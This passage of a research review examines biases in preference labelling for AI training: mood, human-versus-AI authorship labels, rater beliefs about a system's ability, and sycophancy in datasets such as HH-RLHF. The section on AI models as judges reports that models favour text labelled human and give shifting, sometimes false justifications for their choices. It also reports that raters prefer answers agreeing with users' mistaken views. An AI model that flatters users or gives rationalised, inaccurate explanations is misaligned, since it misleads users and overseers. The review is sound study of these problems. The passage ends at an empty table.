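
*Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect* (Mayer, Gaschke and colleagues, 1992) tested whether people consider events more likely, or qualities more typical, when these match their mood. Someone in a good mood, for example, should think good weather more likely. These judgments are closer to a rater's task of judging someone else's writing than judgments of life satisfaction are, because they are not about the person making them. The effect held for several specific emotions in a study of 202 people, for a variety of tasks in a study of 1,065, and outside the laboratory in a statewide sample of 524.

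These samples were far larger than those in the early life-satisfaction experiments, but Mayer and colleagues studied people's existing moods rather than inducing them. A generally gloomy person is likely to be in a low mood on the day of the study and to expect bad things, even if the mood doesn't cause the expectation. The effects could also be small and still be statistically significant, since a correlation of only 0.06 is significant in a sample of 1,065.

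In the 2021 experiments reported in *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, researchers tried to put participants in a good or bad mood. Most entered the intended mood, but their answers about their work, health and personality changed little or not at all. A second experiment gave the same result. Mood may have affected a few items, including job satisfaction, support from colleagues and having "too much to do", but the researchers ran so many statistical tests that some of these differences could be due to chance. They caution that their conclusion may apply only to neutrally worded questions. Raters may have to answer questions that are not neutrally worded, such as "Which reply is more comforting?"

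The meta-analysis *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 published and unpublished tests of whether unrelated disgust makes people condemn wrongdoing more harshly. The average effect was d = 0.11, and it was strongest when experimenters used unpleasant tastes or smells. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for signs of publication bias, the tendency for unsuccessful experiments to go unpublished, the effect fell to −0.01, effectively zero. They consider even the uncorrected figure an upper limit, because design flaws in many of the experiments could have inflated it. If this result carries over to labelling, a rater who has just read something revolting should not judge an unrelated answer about ethics much more harshly.

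Grouping all bad moods together could hide effects that work in opposite directions. According to the appraisal-tendency framework, each emotion comes with a sense of how certain and controllable events are. Anger makes events seem certain and controllable, so it should make people more willing to take risks, while fear should make them less willing. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022), a meta-analysis of 28 experiments, partly supported these predictions. Different unpleasant emotions had different effects. The effects did not depend on the type of choice or whether it had financial consequences, although the researchers acknowledge that small samples may have hidden such differences.

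An earlier meta-analysis by Angie and colleagues (2011) found moderate to large effects of specific emotions on judgments and decisions. It could include only experiments from before the large replications of the 2010s, so its estimates may be exaggerated, like those in the early work on life satisfaction. Results for generosity and helping have also been inconsistent, which prompted a meta-analysis, *The Impact of Incidental Emotion on Prosocial Behavior* (2025). But helping someone is a decision about what to do, which is less similar to labelling than a judgment of quality is.

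If the results on risk apply to labelling, they suggest that different bad moods could shift labels in different directions. An angry rater might prefer a confident investment plan, while an anxious rater might prefer a cautious one. These shifts would partly cancel out in a mixed group of raters, but not in a group whose members were all anxious about the same thing.

### Judging texts and choosing between two things

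Mood may affect how well raters tell a stronger answer from a weaker one, since sad people examine arguments more closely than happy people do. According to Schwarz and Clore, researchers had replicated this result many times by 2003. But in the original experiment, each participant received either strong arguments or weak ones, and did not compare the two.

If comparing answers works the same way, happy raters would see less difference between a good answer and a poor one. The effect would be greatest when the poor answer is just as fluent, since a happy rater might not read closely enough to notice its flaw.

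Many labelling forms also ask raters to score qualities such as accuracy and tone separately. People who like one quality tend to score the others higher too, which psychologists call a halo effect. Sinclair (1988), whose work Schwarz and Clore cite, found that a sad mood reduced halo effects when people formed impressions of others. A happy rater who enjoys an answer's jokes might therefore give it a higher accuracy score than a sad rater would.

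*Ambiguity Processing Bias Induced by Depressed Mood Is Associated with Diminished Pleasantness* used a task closer to a forced choice. About 120 participants judged cues that could signal a punishment, including an ambiguous one. A sad mood made the cues seem less pleasant, and people who found them less pleasant were more likely to interpret the ambiguous cue as a punishment. The estimated effect of mood through pleasantness was −0.10 for experimentally induced moods and −0.09 for participants' existing depressed moods. This fits the idea that people use their feelings to interpret unclear information. But the researchers did not vary the cues' pleasantness separately from mood, so mood may have affected both responses without one leading to the other.

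The dessert experiment by Qiu and Yeung is a more direct test, because people in an induced mood chose between two things. But it had so few students that the difference of about 1.3 in log-odds between the happy and unhappy students could plausibly be as small as 0.2 or as large as 2.4. The early experiments on life satisfaction were also small and reported large effects, so a larger repetition of the dessert experiment might well find a smaller effect.

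Simonsohn reported in 2007 that in real university admissions decisions, applicants' academic qualities counted for more on cloudy days and their other qualities for more on sunny days. If so, the weight of a feature, b in the formula for comparisons, changed with the weather. A cloudy day would then help a studious applicant and harm a sociable one, even if the admissions staff were no stricter overall. But Simonsohn did not assign the staff to moods, and later evidence that weather has little effect on mood makes it less likely that mood was the reason.

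### When judgments move away from the mood

Something that improves people's mood can also make them judge some things less favorably. In one early experiment, people completed a questionnaire in either a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room were more satisfied with their lives, as mood-congruent judgment predicts, but less satisfied with their housing. Västfjäll and colleagues discuss the housing result as an example of contrast. The pleasant room improved people's mood, but it also gave them a high standard to compare their homes with.

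This kind of contrast can often occur in labelling sessions. An excellent story may put a rater in a good mood but also make the next story seem flat. If the rater scores each story separately, the second may get a lower score than it would have after a dull one. If the rater is instead choosing between two new stories, the earlier one would lower their opinion of both. It would affect the choice only if one of the new stories resembled it more closely, for instance by attempting the same kind of humour and failing.

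Västfjäll and colleagues cite an experiment in which sad people overestimated the likelihood of sad events, and angry people overestimated the likelihood of events that would make them angry. The bias reversed among participants who put more effort into the task, perhaps because they had noticed the emotion and overcorrected for it. Two equally irritable raters could therefore make opposite errors if one is swayed by the irritation and the other overcorrects for it.

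If some people overcorrect for their mood while others show the ordinary effect, the average effect could be close to zero even though mood changed many individual judgments. This is one reason to be cautious about the null results from the large studies. But overcorrection probably doesn't explain all of them, because it would have to cancel the ordinary effect almost exactly in many different samples.

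### What carries over to preference labels

None of these experiments tested whether mood changes people's preferences between AI answers. Mood could affect those preferences more or less than it affects judgments of life satisfaction. People know a great deal about their own lives, and Lucas notes that important matters such as health and close relationships tend to be on their minds already, which may keep their life satisfaction steady from day to day. A rater has no such knowledge of two poems that a model has just written, so mood may have more influence. But the rater can reread the poems, which may reduce that influence. The theories predict that mood matters less for facts a rater can check than for tone, but the experiments did not measure this.

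The effect of mood also depends on the response format. Most of the estimates come from ratings of single items, which include any shift that mood causes in the ratings of all items. Suppose raters in a bad mood give a thumbs up to half of all answers, and a good mood raises their opinion of every answer by 0.15 standard deviations. In a good mood they would then approve about 56%. If they chose between two answers instead, the shift would cancel out because it would raise their opinion of both equally.

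Average ratings can also hide effects of mood that comparisons would show. If a bad mood makes raters like warm replies less and plain replies more, by the same amount, their average rating stays the same, but their choices between warm and plain replies change. An experiment on life satisfaction can't detect this, because each person rates only their own life. The replications are therefore good evidence that mood shifts all ratings together by only a small amount, but much weaker evidence about whether it affects ratings of some replies differently from others.

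Laboratory moods are probably stronger than most people's moods at work. An experiment typically compares people who have just recalled something happy with people who have just recalled something sad, while moods on an ordinary working day usually fall between the two. A d of 0.15 between two such groups therefore suggests an even smaller difference between a rater's average day and a slightly bad one. But a bereavement or months of stress could be worse than anything an experimenter would be allowed to create, and could affect a rater's concentration as well as mood.

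Participants in these experiments also usually made their judgments soon after the mood began, whereas a rater may label answers for hours. If people stop using a mood as information once they have attributed it to something, the mood might affect only the first few labels of a session. If the mood regains its influence over time, as Simonsohn considers possible, the effect could return after every break. Researchers could test which happens by recording raters' moods at the start of a session and showing them the same pairs of answers at different points during the session.

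## Experiments that change what raters are told about the source

The effect of an expectation is easier to test than the effect of a mood. Researchers can show two groups the same text, tell one group that a person wrote it and the other that an AI did, and compare the judgments. Any difference beyond chance must come from what the groups were told. Most experiments of this kind found that people judge a text less favourably when they believe an AI wrote it, but the size of the effect varies widely and one experiment found no reliable effect. Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for longer. A doctor who knows which patients received a new treatment may see more improvement in them than there is.

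### Expectancy research before AI

*Interpersonal expectancy effects* (Rosenthal and Rubin, 1978) summarised 345 experiments on how one person's expectations affect another's behaviour. The experiments covered eight areas, including reaction times, inkblot tests, animal learning and the perception of other people. In the early ones, experimenters tended to get the results they expected because they unwittingly treated their subjects in ways that produced them. Later work extended the idea to teachers, employers and therapists. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, nobody seriously doubts any longer that such effects exist.

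Most of these effects depend on a response from the other person. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may give that pupil more help, and the pupil then does better. A finished poem can't respond to a rater's expectations, so this research is weaker evidence about preference labels than the number of experiments suggests. It is more relevant when raters talk with a model before rating it. A rater who expects a model to do badly could ask it vaguer questions and get worse answers.

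### Two assessors for the same patient

In some medical trials, two assessors judge each patient's progress, and only one of them knows which treatment the patient received. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) collected 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*. The assessors gave yes-or-no verdicts, mostly on matters that required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed.

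For each trial, the researchers calculated two odds ratios, one from the unblinded assessors and one from the blinded assessors. Each compares the odds of treatment failure in the treated group with the odds in the control group. They divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one, so a result below 1 means the treatment looked better to assessors who knew who had received it. The average was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96).

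The natural logarithm of 0.64 is −0.45, so knowledge of the treatment shifted the comparison by about 0.45 in log-odds. A shift that large would turn an even choice between two answers into a 61% preference for one of them.

The unblinded assessors were more lenient than the blinded ones, especially towards treated patients. They recorded 18% fewer failures in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups. The leniency towards both groups resembles a common shift, which largely cancels out when researchers compare the groups. The extra leniency towards treated patients is a differential shift that made the treatments look better than they were.

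The two kinds of assessor nevertheless agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial. Hróbjartsson and colleagues also calculated the share of patients whose verdicts would have to change to remove the bias from each trial, and the median was only 3%. Two raters can therefore agree most of the time even when only one of them is substantially biased.

A companion review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013), covered assessors who gave scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, the treatment effect was 0.23 standard deviations larger (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40) when assessors knew which treatment patients had received. Statisticians often multiply standard deviations by about 1.8 to convert them to log-odds. This turns 0.23 into 0.42, which is close to the result for yes-or-no verdicts.

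The blinded and unblinded assessors differed in more than what they knew. In two trials of wrinkle treatments, the unblinded assessor was the doctor who had given the injections and saw the patient in person, while the blinded assessors looked at photographs. A doctor also has a personal interest in a treatment's success, whereas most raters have no personal interest in either answer. However, neither review found that the bias clearly depended on how involved the unblinded assessor was in the trial.

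### A larger study that found no average effect

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, reached a different result with far more data. Their MetaBLIND study covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses. They used 397 trials whose outcomes required judgment to compare the estimated effects of similar treatments with and without blinded assessors. The average ratio between these effects was 1.01 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no bias. If assessors' expectations were biasing the outcomes, one would expect the ratio to fall as the outcomes became more subjective, but it did not.

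The main difference is that the reviews by Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two judgments of the same patients in the same trial, while MetaBLIND compared different trials, which may differ in many ways besides blinding. Moustgaard and colleagues give the example of trials designed to resemble everyday medical practice, which may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits because patients follow their treatment less strictly. The smaller benefits could hide exaggeration by unblinded assessors. Some supposedly blinded assessors may also have worked out who received the treatment, which would make blinded and unblinded trials more alike.

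Comparisons within a trial avoid these problems, but few trials have two sets of assessors, and those that do may be unusual. The bias also varied between trials, with ratios from 0.02 to 14.4 in the 2012 review, so an average from 21 trials is a rough guide.

*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined 47 studies of blinding. For yes-or-no outcomes, the ratio for unblinded assessors was 0.86 (interval 0.81 to 0.92) in comparisons within trials and 0.82 in comparisons between trials. The one estimate that adjusted for other weaknesses in trial design was 1.04, but it came from the same 397 trials as the MetaBLIND result, so it does not independently support that result.

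The studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, because a true average of about 0.9 would lie inside every estimate's interval. That is a shift of about 0.1 in log-odds, or a change from 50% to 53% in an even choice. An average of this size could come from many trials with no bias and a few with a large bias. Moustgaard and colleagues describe the within-trial evidence as strong for "specific settings", but say it is unclear what those settings have in common.

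A rater resembles a patient in a trial as well as an assessor, because labels often record the rater's own reaction to an answer. Evidence about patients who know their treatment is also mixed. Moustgaard and colleagues found no clear average effect, but they cite a review of 12 trials that randomly assigned whether patients knew their treatment. In trials of complementary medicine, patients who knew reported benefits larger by 0.56 standard deviations. The more recent *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared reports of side effects across trials. Blinding the patients made a difference, but blinding the assessors did not (a ratio of 1.00 from 858 trials). If labelling is similar, raters' expectations should affect their answers to "which reply do you prefer?" more than their answers to "which reply contains an error?"

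### Choosing between a human text and an AI text

The French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these retellings from the English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the story in the same 30 styles. In experiments during 2025, 556 people each compared five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the intended style, such as Cockney or science fiction.

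One group saw the passages labeled only A and B and chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. A second group saw the true labels and chose it 47.8% of the time. A third group saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared to be Queneau's, and chose GPT-4's passage 61.5% of the time.

The gap of 13.7 percentage points between true and swapped labels corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.75, or 0.56 in log-odds. The gap includes the labels' effect twice, because they hurt the AI passage in one group and help it in the other. Compared with no labels, one set of labels shifts the log-odds by about half as much, 0.28. This shift is e in the earlier formula for a heading above one of two replies, and it would turn an even choice into a 57% preference.

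The two labels also differed in prestige. One read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Some participants may have been deferring to a published author instead of marking down AI writing. Haverals and Martin tested neutral labels only on AI judges, so the human result doesn't show which explanation is right.

Participants also took longer without labels, about 116 seconds compared with about 90. Those who saw labels may have used them as a shortcut, but the difference in time does not show how they decided.

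In one of the styles, the lipogram, the passage must not contain the letter "e", which anyone can check. GPT-4's version broke this rule nine times. Only 18% of people chose it when it was labelled as Queneau's, compared with 39% when they knew an AI had written it. The favourable label did not help a passage with a visible fault, which fits the theory that expectations matter most where quality is hard to judge. But only about 30 people saw this pair in each condition, so the figures for any single style are unreliable.

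*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger effect with more ordinary writing. Raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, made 16,200 judgments comparing human and AI versions of encyclopedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. The AI versions came from GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model, and the results were similar for all three.

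Without labels, raters slightly preferred the AI texts. In the summary task, for example, they chose the AI version 55% of the time. That share fell to 39% with true labels and rose to 77% with swapped labels.

In the unlabelled condition, the researchers asked raters to guess which text a person had written before choosing the better one. The condition was therefore not entirely neutral, because every rater was thinking about authorship. They could barely tell the difference, guessing wrong half the time for the introductions and persuasive paragraphs and 43% of the time for the summaries.

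The table shows how often judges chose the AI text in each experiment. The last column is half the log-odds gap between true and swapped labels, as calculated above for the literary passages. The row for 14 AI judges comes from a second experiment by Haverals and Martin.

| Judges and task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Effect of labels (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 0.28 |
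| People, encyclopedia introductions (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 0.69 |
| People, news summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 0.81 |
| People, persuasive paragraphs (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 0.67 |
| 13 AI judges, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 0.72 |
| 14 AI judges, literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 0.53 |

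### AI models as judges

Developers and researchers now often use AI models instead of people to compare answers. Haverals and Martin gave 13 models the same pairs of passages and the same labels as their human participants. The gap between true and swapped labels was 34.3 percentage points for the models and 13.7 for people, and every model showed a larger effect than the human average.

The gap in the models' judgments was about as large when the labels read "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when they favoured the AI by contrasting "an award-winning AI" with "a human". Queneau's fame therefore does not explain the result for the models. In the second experiment, 14 models judged passages by 14 different AI writers, and the gap was 25.8 points, so the effect did not depend on anything peculiar to GPT-4's writing.

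Haverals and Martin conclude that AI models amplify a human prejudice, and that holds for their own participants. But the people who judged introductions, summaries and paragraphs for Zhu and colleagues reacted to labels about as strongly as the 13 models did. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it gives reason to doubt that AI judges are always more sensitive to labels than people are.

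Unlike the human participants, the models also had to explain their choices. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations, in which the same model discussed the same two passages under true and swapped labels. In about a third of the pairs, the model changed its choice. Its reasons nearly always changed too. One model, given the true labels, praised the translator's heavy phonetic spelling of Cockney as a sign of commitment to the accent, while another, given the swapped labels, called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible". When an argument was used to support a different passage after the swap, that passage was the one labelled as human at least 85% of the time.

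The models wrote each explanation after making the choice, so it may not describe what caused the choice. Some explanations were false in ways a reviewer could catch by checking the passage, as when one model praised GPT-4's lipogram for leaving out the letter "e". Others, such as those about the Cockney spelling, pointed to real features of the text, and a reviewer who read only one of these would have had little reason to suspect that the label had influenced the choice. Human raters' written reasons might have the same weakness, but this experiment did not test that.

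Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned to defer to people through training on human preferences. They did not compare models before and after that training, so the bias could equally come from the ordinary text the models learned from, which includes criticism of AI writing.

### Judging one text at a time

In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), each participant read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude. The researchers attributed the story to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", attributed it to Claude, or gave no author. They analysed answers from 254 participants, who rated the story for creativity, enjoyment, originality and how likely they were to recommend it.

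The labels had no reliable effect on any of these ratings. On a seven-point scale, the average was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. A simple penalty for AI writing would not explain why the unlabelled story scored lowest.

But the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The difference between the human and AI labels was about 0.14 standard deviations, plus or minus roughly 0.3. The rough conversion used for the medical results turns 0.14 into 0.25 in log-odds, almost the same as the effect that Haverals and Martin found in people. The two experiments seem to disagree mainly because only Haverals and Martin's had enough data to detect an effect of that size.

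Todasco and Cesare did find a large effect on how long people thought the story took to write. People typically estimated 148 minutes for the human author and 6 minutes for Claude. Those who thought a story took longer to write also tended to enjoy it more. An AI label might therefore lower enjoyment by making a story seem effortless, but enjoying a story may also lead people to assume that its author worked hard on it.

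Participants with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when they believed Claude had written it, but those with a high opinion of AI showed no such difference. An average over both groups therefore understates the authorship label's effect on some readers. The same label could also affect two teams of raters differently if one team were more enthusiastic about AI. The researchers measured attitudes with a single question, so this result needs repeating.

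An earlier experiment, in *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (Marco, Rello and Gonzalo, 2024), compared three ways of describing who wrote the same texts. In it, 68 business students scored 60 short film synopses, half by people and half by a small AI model, from 0 to 4 on qualities such as readability, attractiveness and creativity. One group knew that the set was mixed but not who had written each synopsis. A second group saw the true author of each one. The researchers told a third group, falsely, that AI had written them all.

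| What readers believed | Average score, AI synopses | Average score, human synopses | AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed set, authors hidden | 2.11 | 1.85 | 0.26 |
| True author shown | 1.98 | 1.88 | 0.11 |
| AI wrote everything | 2.15 | 1.93 | 0.22 |

The AI model lost more than half of its lead when readers saw the true authors, but kept most of it when they believed that AI had written everything. The formula for comparisons predicts this pattern.

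Readers who thought everything came from AI gave both kinds of synopsis higher creativity scores, by 22% for the AI ones and 21% for the human ones. They also found both kinds more attractive but less readable. The readers may have expected little of an AI and been pleasantly surprised, which would be a contrast effect. Marco and colleagues suggest that AI writing benefits when readers don't see it as competing with people. However, different students took part in each condition, with only about 23 in each if they were divided evenly, so one group could have been more generous than another.

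### Why the results differ

People seemed to react more strongly to labels when choosing between two texts than when rating a single text. One possible reason is that two different labels side by side make the task a choice between a person and a machine. A rater who likes both texts still has to pick one, and the labels offer an easy reason. A rater who reads a single story by Claude can praise it without rejecting a human author.

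Of the 300 people Todasco and Cesare recruited, 43 could not correctly say who had supposedly written the story, although the name had appeared directly above it. The researchers left them out of the analysis. Labels are also harder to overlook in a paired choice, because they are among the most obvious differences between the two options and appear again with each new pair.

The kind of writing may also matter. Among human judges, labels had a larger effect on news summaries than on literary passages. This is the opposite of what one would expect from research cited by Haverals and Martin, in which people trusted algorithms for objective tasks such as forecasting but distrusted them in matters of taste. Errors in the AI texts probably don't explain the difference either, since Zhu and colleagues looked for invented facts in a sample of the texts and found none.

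The raters and their working conditions are a more likely explanation. The Mechanical Turk workers earned 42 to 60 cents per task, and the researchers accepted anyone with an approval rate above 80%. To compare two summaries properly, a worker had to read a full news article. A worker in a hurry could skip the reading and choose the text with the more reassuring label. If that is what happened, labels would affect hurried raters more than careful ones. We can't tell from these experiments, because they differ in format, genre, labels and participants all at once. Researchers could separate the effects by taking raters from the same pool and showing them the same labelled texts, one at a time to some and in pairs to others.

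### When raters have a label to react to

In ordinary preference labelling, raters compare two AI answers with no source labels to react to, and they generally know that both come from an AI. Any general dislike of AI writing should therefore lower their opinion of both answers and mostly cancel out, as it did in the synopsis experiment. Zhu and colleagues warn that a bias against AI text could distort training on human feedback, but every pair they tested included a human text, so their experiment does not show this for pairs of unlabelled AI answers.

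The results apply directly when people compare AI answers with human ones and know which is which. A developer who showed graders the true source could conclude that experts still write better summaries than the model, even if the same graders would have preferred the model's summaries without labels. A reward model trained on those judgments would also be biased, even if its training data left out the labels. Because the graders favored the human texts, it would learn to reward whatever distinguishes them from the AI texts.

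People who use a named product always know whose answers they are rating, so the name can raise or lower the share of answers they give a thumbs up. It should have less effect on which of the product's answers they like best, since all of them carry the same name. Expectations can also bias a comparison of votes from before and after the launch of a new model. Users who have read that the new version is much better may approve more of its answers for that reason, or fewer if it disappoints them.

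Showing raters the names of two competing models creates different expectations from labeling responses "human" or "AI". None of the experiments described here asked people to choose between responses labeled with two model names, so we can't use their results to predict the size of the effect. It would presumably depend on each rater's opinion of the two companies. Opposite loyalties could partly cancel out in a large pool of raters, but a widely shared belief that one model is the best would not.

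Raters may also guess the source from the writing. Suppose they respond to a guess as strongly as they would to a label, and guess correctly with probability q. Correct guesses shift the comparison by e in one direction and wrong guesses shift it by e in the other, so the average shift is roughly e × (2q − 1). If e is 0.28, the average shift would be 0.04 for raters who guess right 57% of the time, as the Mechanical Turk workers did for summaries, and 0.22 for raters who guess right 90% of the time.

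Those workers judged only a few pairs each. A rater who reads one company's answers every day for months has far more chances to learn a model's habits, such as a common opening phrase or frequent bullet points. If that rater thinks well of the model, answers with those habits will win more often than they should. Because the habits are part of the text, the reward model can learn to reward them, even though the rater was never told which model wrote the answers.

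## Studies of prior beliefs in preference labelling

One experiment changed people's beliefs about a system's ability and then collected preference labels. Most of the evidence on beliefs about an answer's subject comes from patterns in existing labels, which makes cause and effect harder to establish.

### The self-driving car experiment

The most direct experiment is about driving rather than text. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to three groups. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash. The third saw no introductory video.

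Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. All the driving was legal, and both clips in a pair showed the same route for the same length of time. In one pair, one clip shows the car overtaking a slow driver and the other shows it staying behind. The overtaking succeeds, but a less skilful car that tried to copy it might not get back into its lane. The instructions said that the answers would help to improve the car, which gave people a reason to think about how it would drive in future.

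Of 259 participants, 146 passed quality checks, such as preferring normal driving to a crash into a guardrail. The researchers randomly dropped eight more to leave 46 in each group. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good drive (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta, which measures the size of the difference, was 0.31, so if you pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash will have the more cautious average about two times in three.

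Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.229 for the crash and 0.847 for the good drive). The experiment therefore shows that opposite impressions of a car lead to different labels, but it does not show that either impression changes the labels people would ordinarily give. With only 46 people per group, it could easily have missed a moderate effect of either video alone.

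The researchers also used only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence, arguing that low confidence on online platforms often reflects rushed or inattentive answers. But people reported their confidence after watching the video, so the video could have made the groups differ by affecting which answers counted, even if it didn't change anyone's choices. Suppose everyone chooses the cautious drive in 9 of the 15 pairs, whatever they watched. After the crash video, they might be extremely confident about 6 of their cautious choices and 2 of their fast ones, so 75% of the answers that count are cautious. After the good drive, they might be extremely confident about 4 of each, so 50% are cautious.

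The filter could also hide part of a real effect, because it removes close calls, where a belief about the car should matter most. Repeating the analysis with every answer would show which problem is larger. Either way, developers usually train on uncertain labels too, so we can't tell from the result how much such beliefs would change an ordinary dataset.

Another possibility is that the crash video frightened people without changing their beliefs about this car. Immediately after the video, participants described which skills the car still needed, and GPT-4 rated those descriptions for safety. The ratings were lower after the crash video, which Dandekar and colleagues take as evidence that beliefs had changed. But people who had just watched a car drift across lanes would probably mention lane-keeping even if they were only describing the video. Showing a crash by a different company's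 car could help to separate the effect of fear from the effect of beliefs about this car.

### When a belief about ability belongs in a preference

Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters are right to consider what a system can do. In the usual model of preferences, a rater judges only what happens in the clip. An alternative is to judge each action by how well things would turn out if the system behaved perfectly afterwards. In their belief-based model, the rater instead assumes that the system will behave as the rater believes it will:

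P(fast) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α[A(fast) − A(cautious)]))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a different kind of score. The score A adds up how much better each action in the clip is than the system's usual behaviour in that situation, given what the rater believes about the system. The number α is larger when the rater chooses more consistently.

In a simple hypothetical game, a safe move scores 0 and a risky move leads to a second decision that wins or loses 1 point. A rater who believes the system will win 90% of the time values the risky move at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the system actually wins 40% of the time, the move is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. With α set to 1, a rater with the same goals has a 69% chance of preferring the risky move under the first belief and a 45% chance under the accurate one.

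Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a wrong belief can cost. Let δ be the rater's error about the value of one action in one situation, and let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expected return is the total discounted reward that the system collects on average. Then

return with the wrong belief ≥ return with the ideal belief − δ/(1 − γ)

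The worst case is a system that faces the same situation at every step and loses δ each time. Its total loss is δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ). With δ at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the loss can't exceed 5. A refined bound accounts for how often the system is in that situation. If this is 2% of the time, the limit falls to 0.1. There is no loss if the error is too small to change which action looks best.

The proof assumes that raters never choose at random, that each clip shows a single action, and that training follows every preference exactly. It also treats each situation separately. In a neural network, a wrong label in one situation can change behaviour in others, so the bound doesn't apply directly to a language model.

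The researchers tested the idea with simulated raters and an agent that had to cross a grid to a goal without falling off a cliff. They made the agent clumsy by having it move at random some of the time, and varied how clumsy the raters believed it was. The table shows the average return after training.

| Random moves that raters assume | Agent makes none | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
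|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result for three of the four agents. The exception was the agent that moved at random 10% of the time, which did better when raters believed it made no random moves. Raters who overestimated a clumsy agent taught it to walk close to the cliff, where it often fell. Larger errors weren't always worse. For the agent that made no random moves, assuming that 50% of its moves were random gave a higher return than assuming 30%.

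A rater who judges an overtaking manoeuvre has to assume something about whether the car will get back into its lane. Even assuming perfect driving is a belief about the car, and for most cars it is false. Raters therefore can't avoid having a belief about the system, and the problem arises only when that belief is wrong. Ideally, they would have an accurate belief about what the system will be able to do after training, but nobody can know this exactly in advance.

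This argument applies more to AI agents that carry out long tasks than to finished text. A rater can see a whole poem and judge its quality without considering the model's ability. But a plan to delete a company's old database before testing the new one may be acceptable from a very reliable agent and reckless from an ordinary one. A rater who compares the first steps of two such plans should therefore consider which agent will carry them out.

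### Agreement with the user's views

Beliefs about the subject can affect labels in more than one way. Suppose a student writes, "I'm a visual learner, so how should I revise for my biology exam?" One answer suggests videos and diagrams to suit the student's learning style. The other explains that people don't learn faster when teaching matches their preferred style, and recommends practice tests. A rater may choose the first answer because they believe in learning styles too, or because they think the student would like it.

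The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which studied HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's stated or implied views. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each feature contributed to the raters' choices. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in unseen pairs, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data.

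All else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. A change from 50% to 56% is about 0.24 in log-odds. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

The regression can't show why raters preferred agreement. When a user is right, an answer that agrees with them is also correct, so raters may have been responding partly to accuracy that GPT-4's truthfulness scores missed. The study also had no record of the raters' own beliefs.

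In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts that stated 266 common misconceptions, including the one about learning styles. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that convincingly supported the misconception and one that corrected it. They had no internet access and weren't the users who held the mistaken belief. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that the model Claude 2 had rated as more likely to be true. Some raters may have already believed those misconceptions, while others may have found the false answer persuasive. Asking raters about each claim beforehand would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

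More recent findings are less uniform. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. The grader's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched human judgments about 92% of the time. They applied the grader to HH-RLHF, to Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on answers to their own questions, and to Community Alignment, the five-country dataset whose instructions asked raters for their genuine opinions.

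| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Chosen answer agreed less | Gap (points) | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
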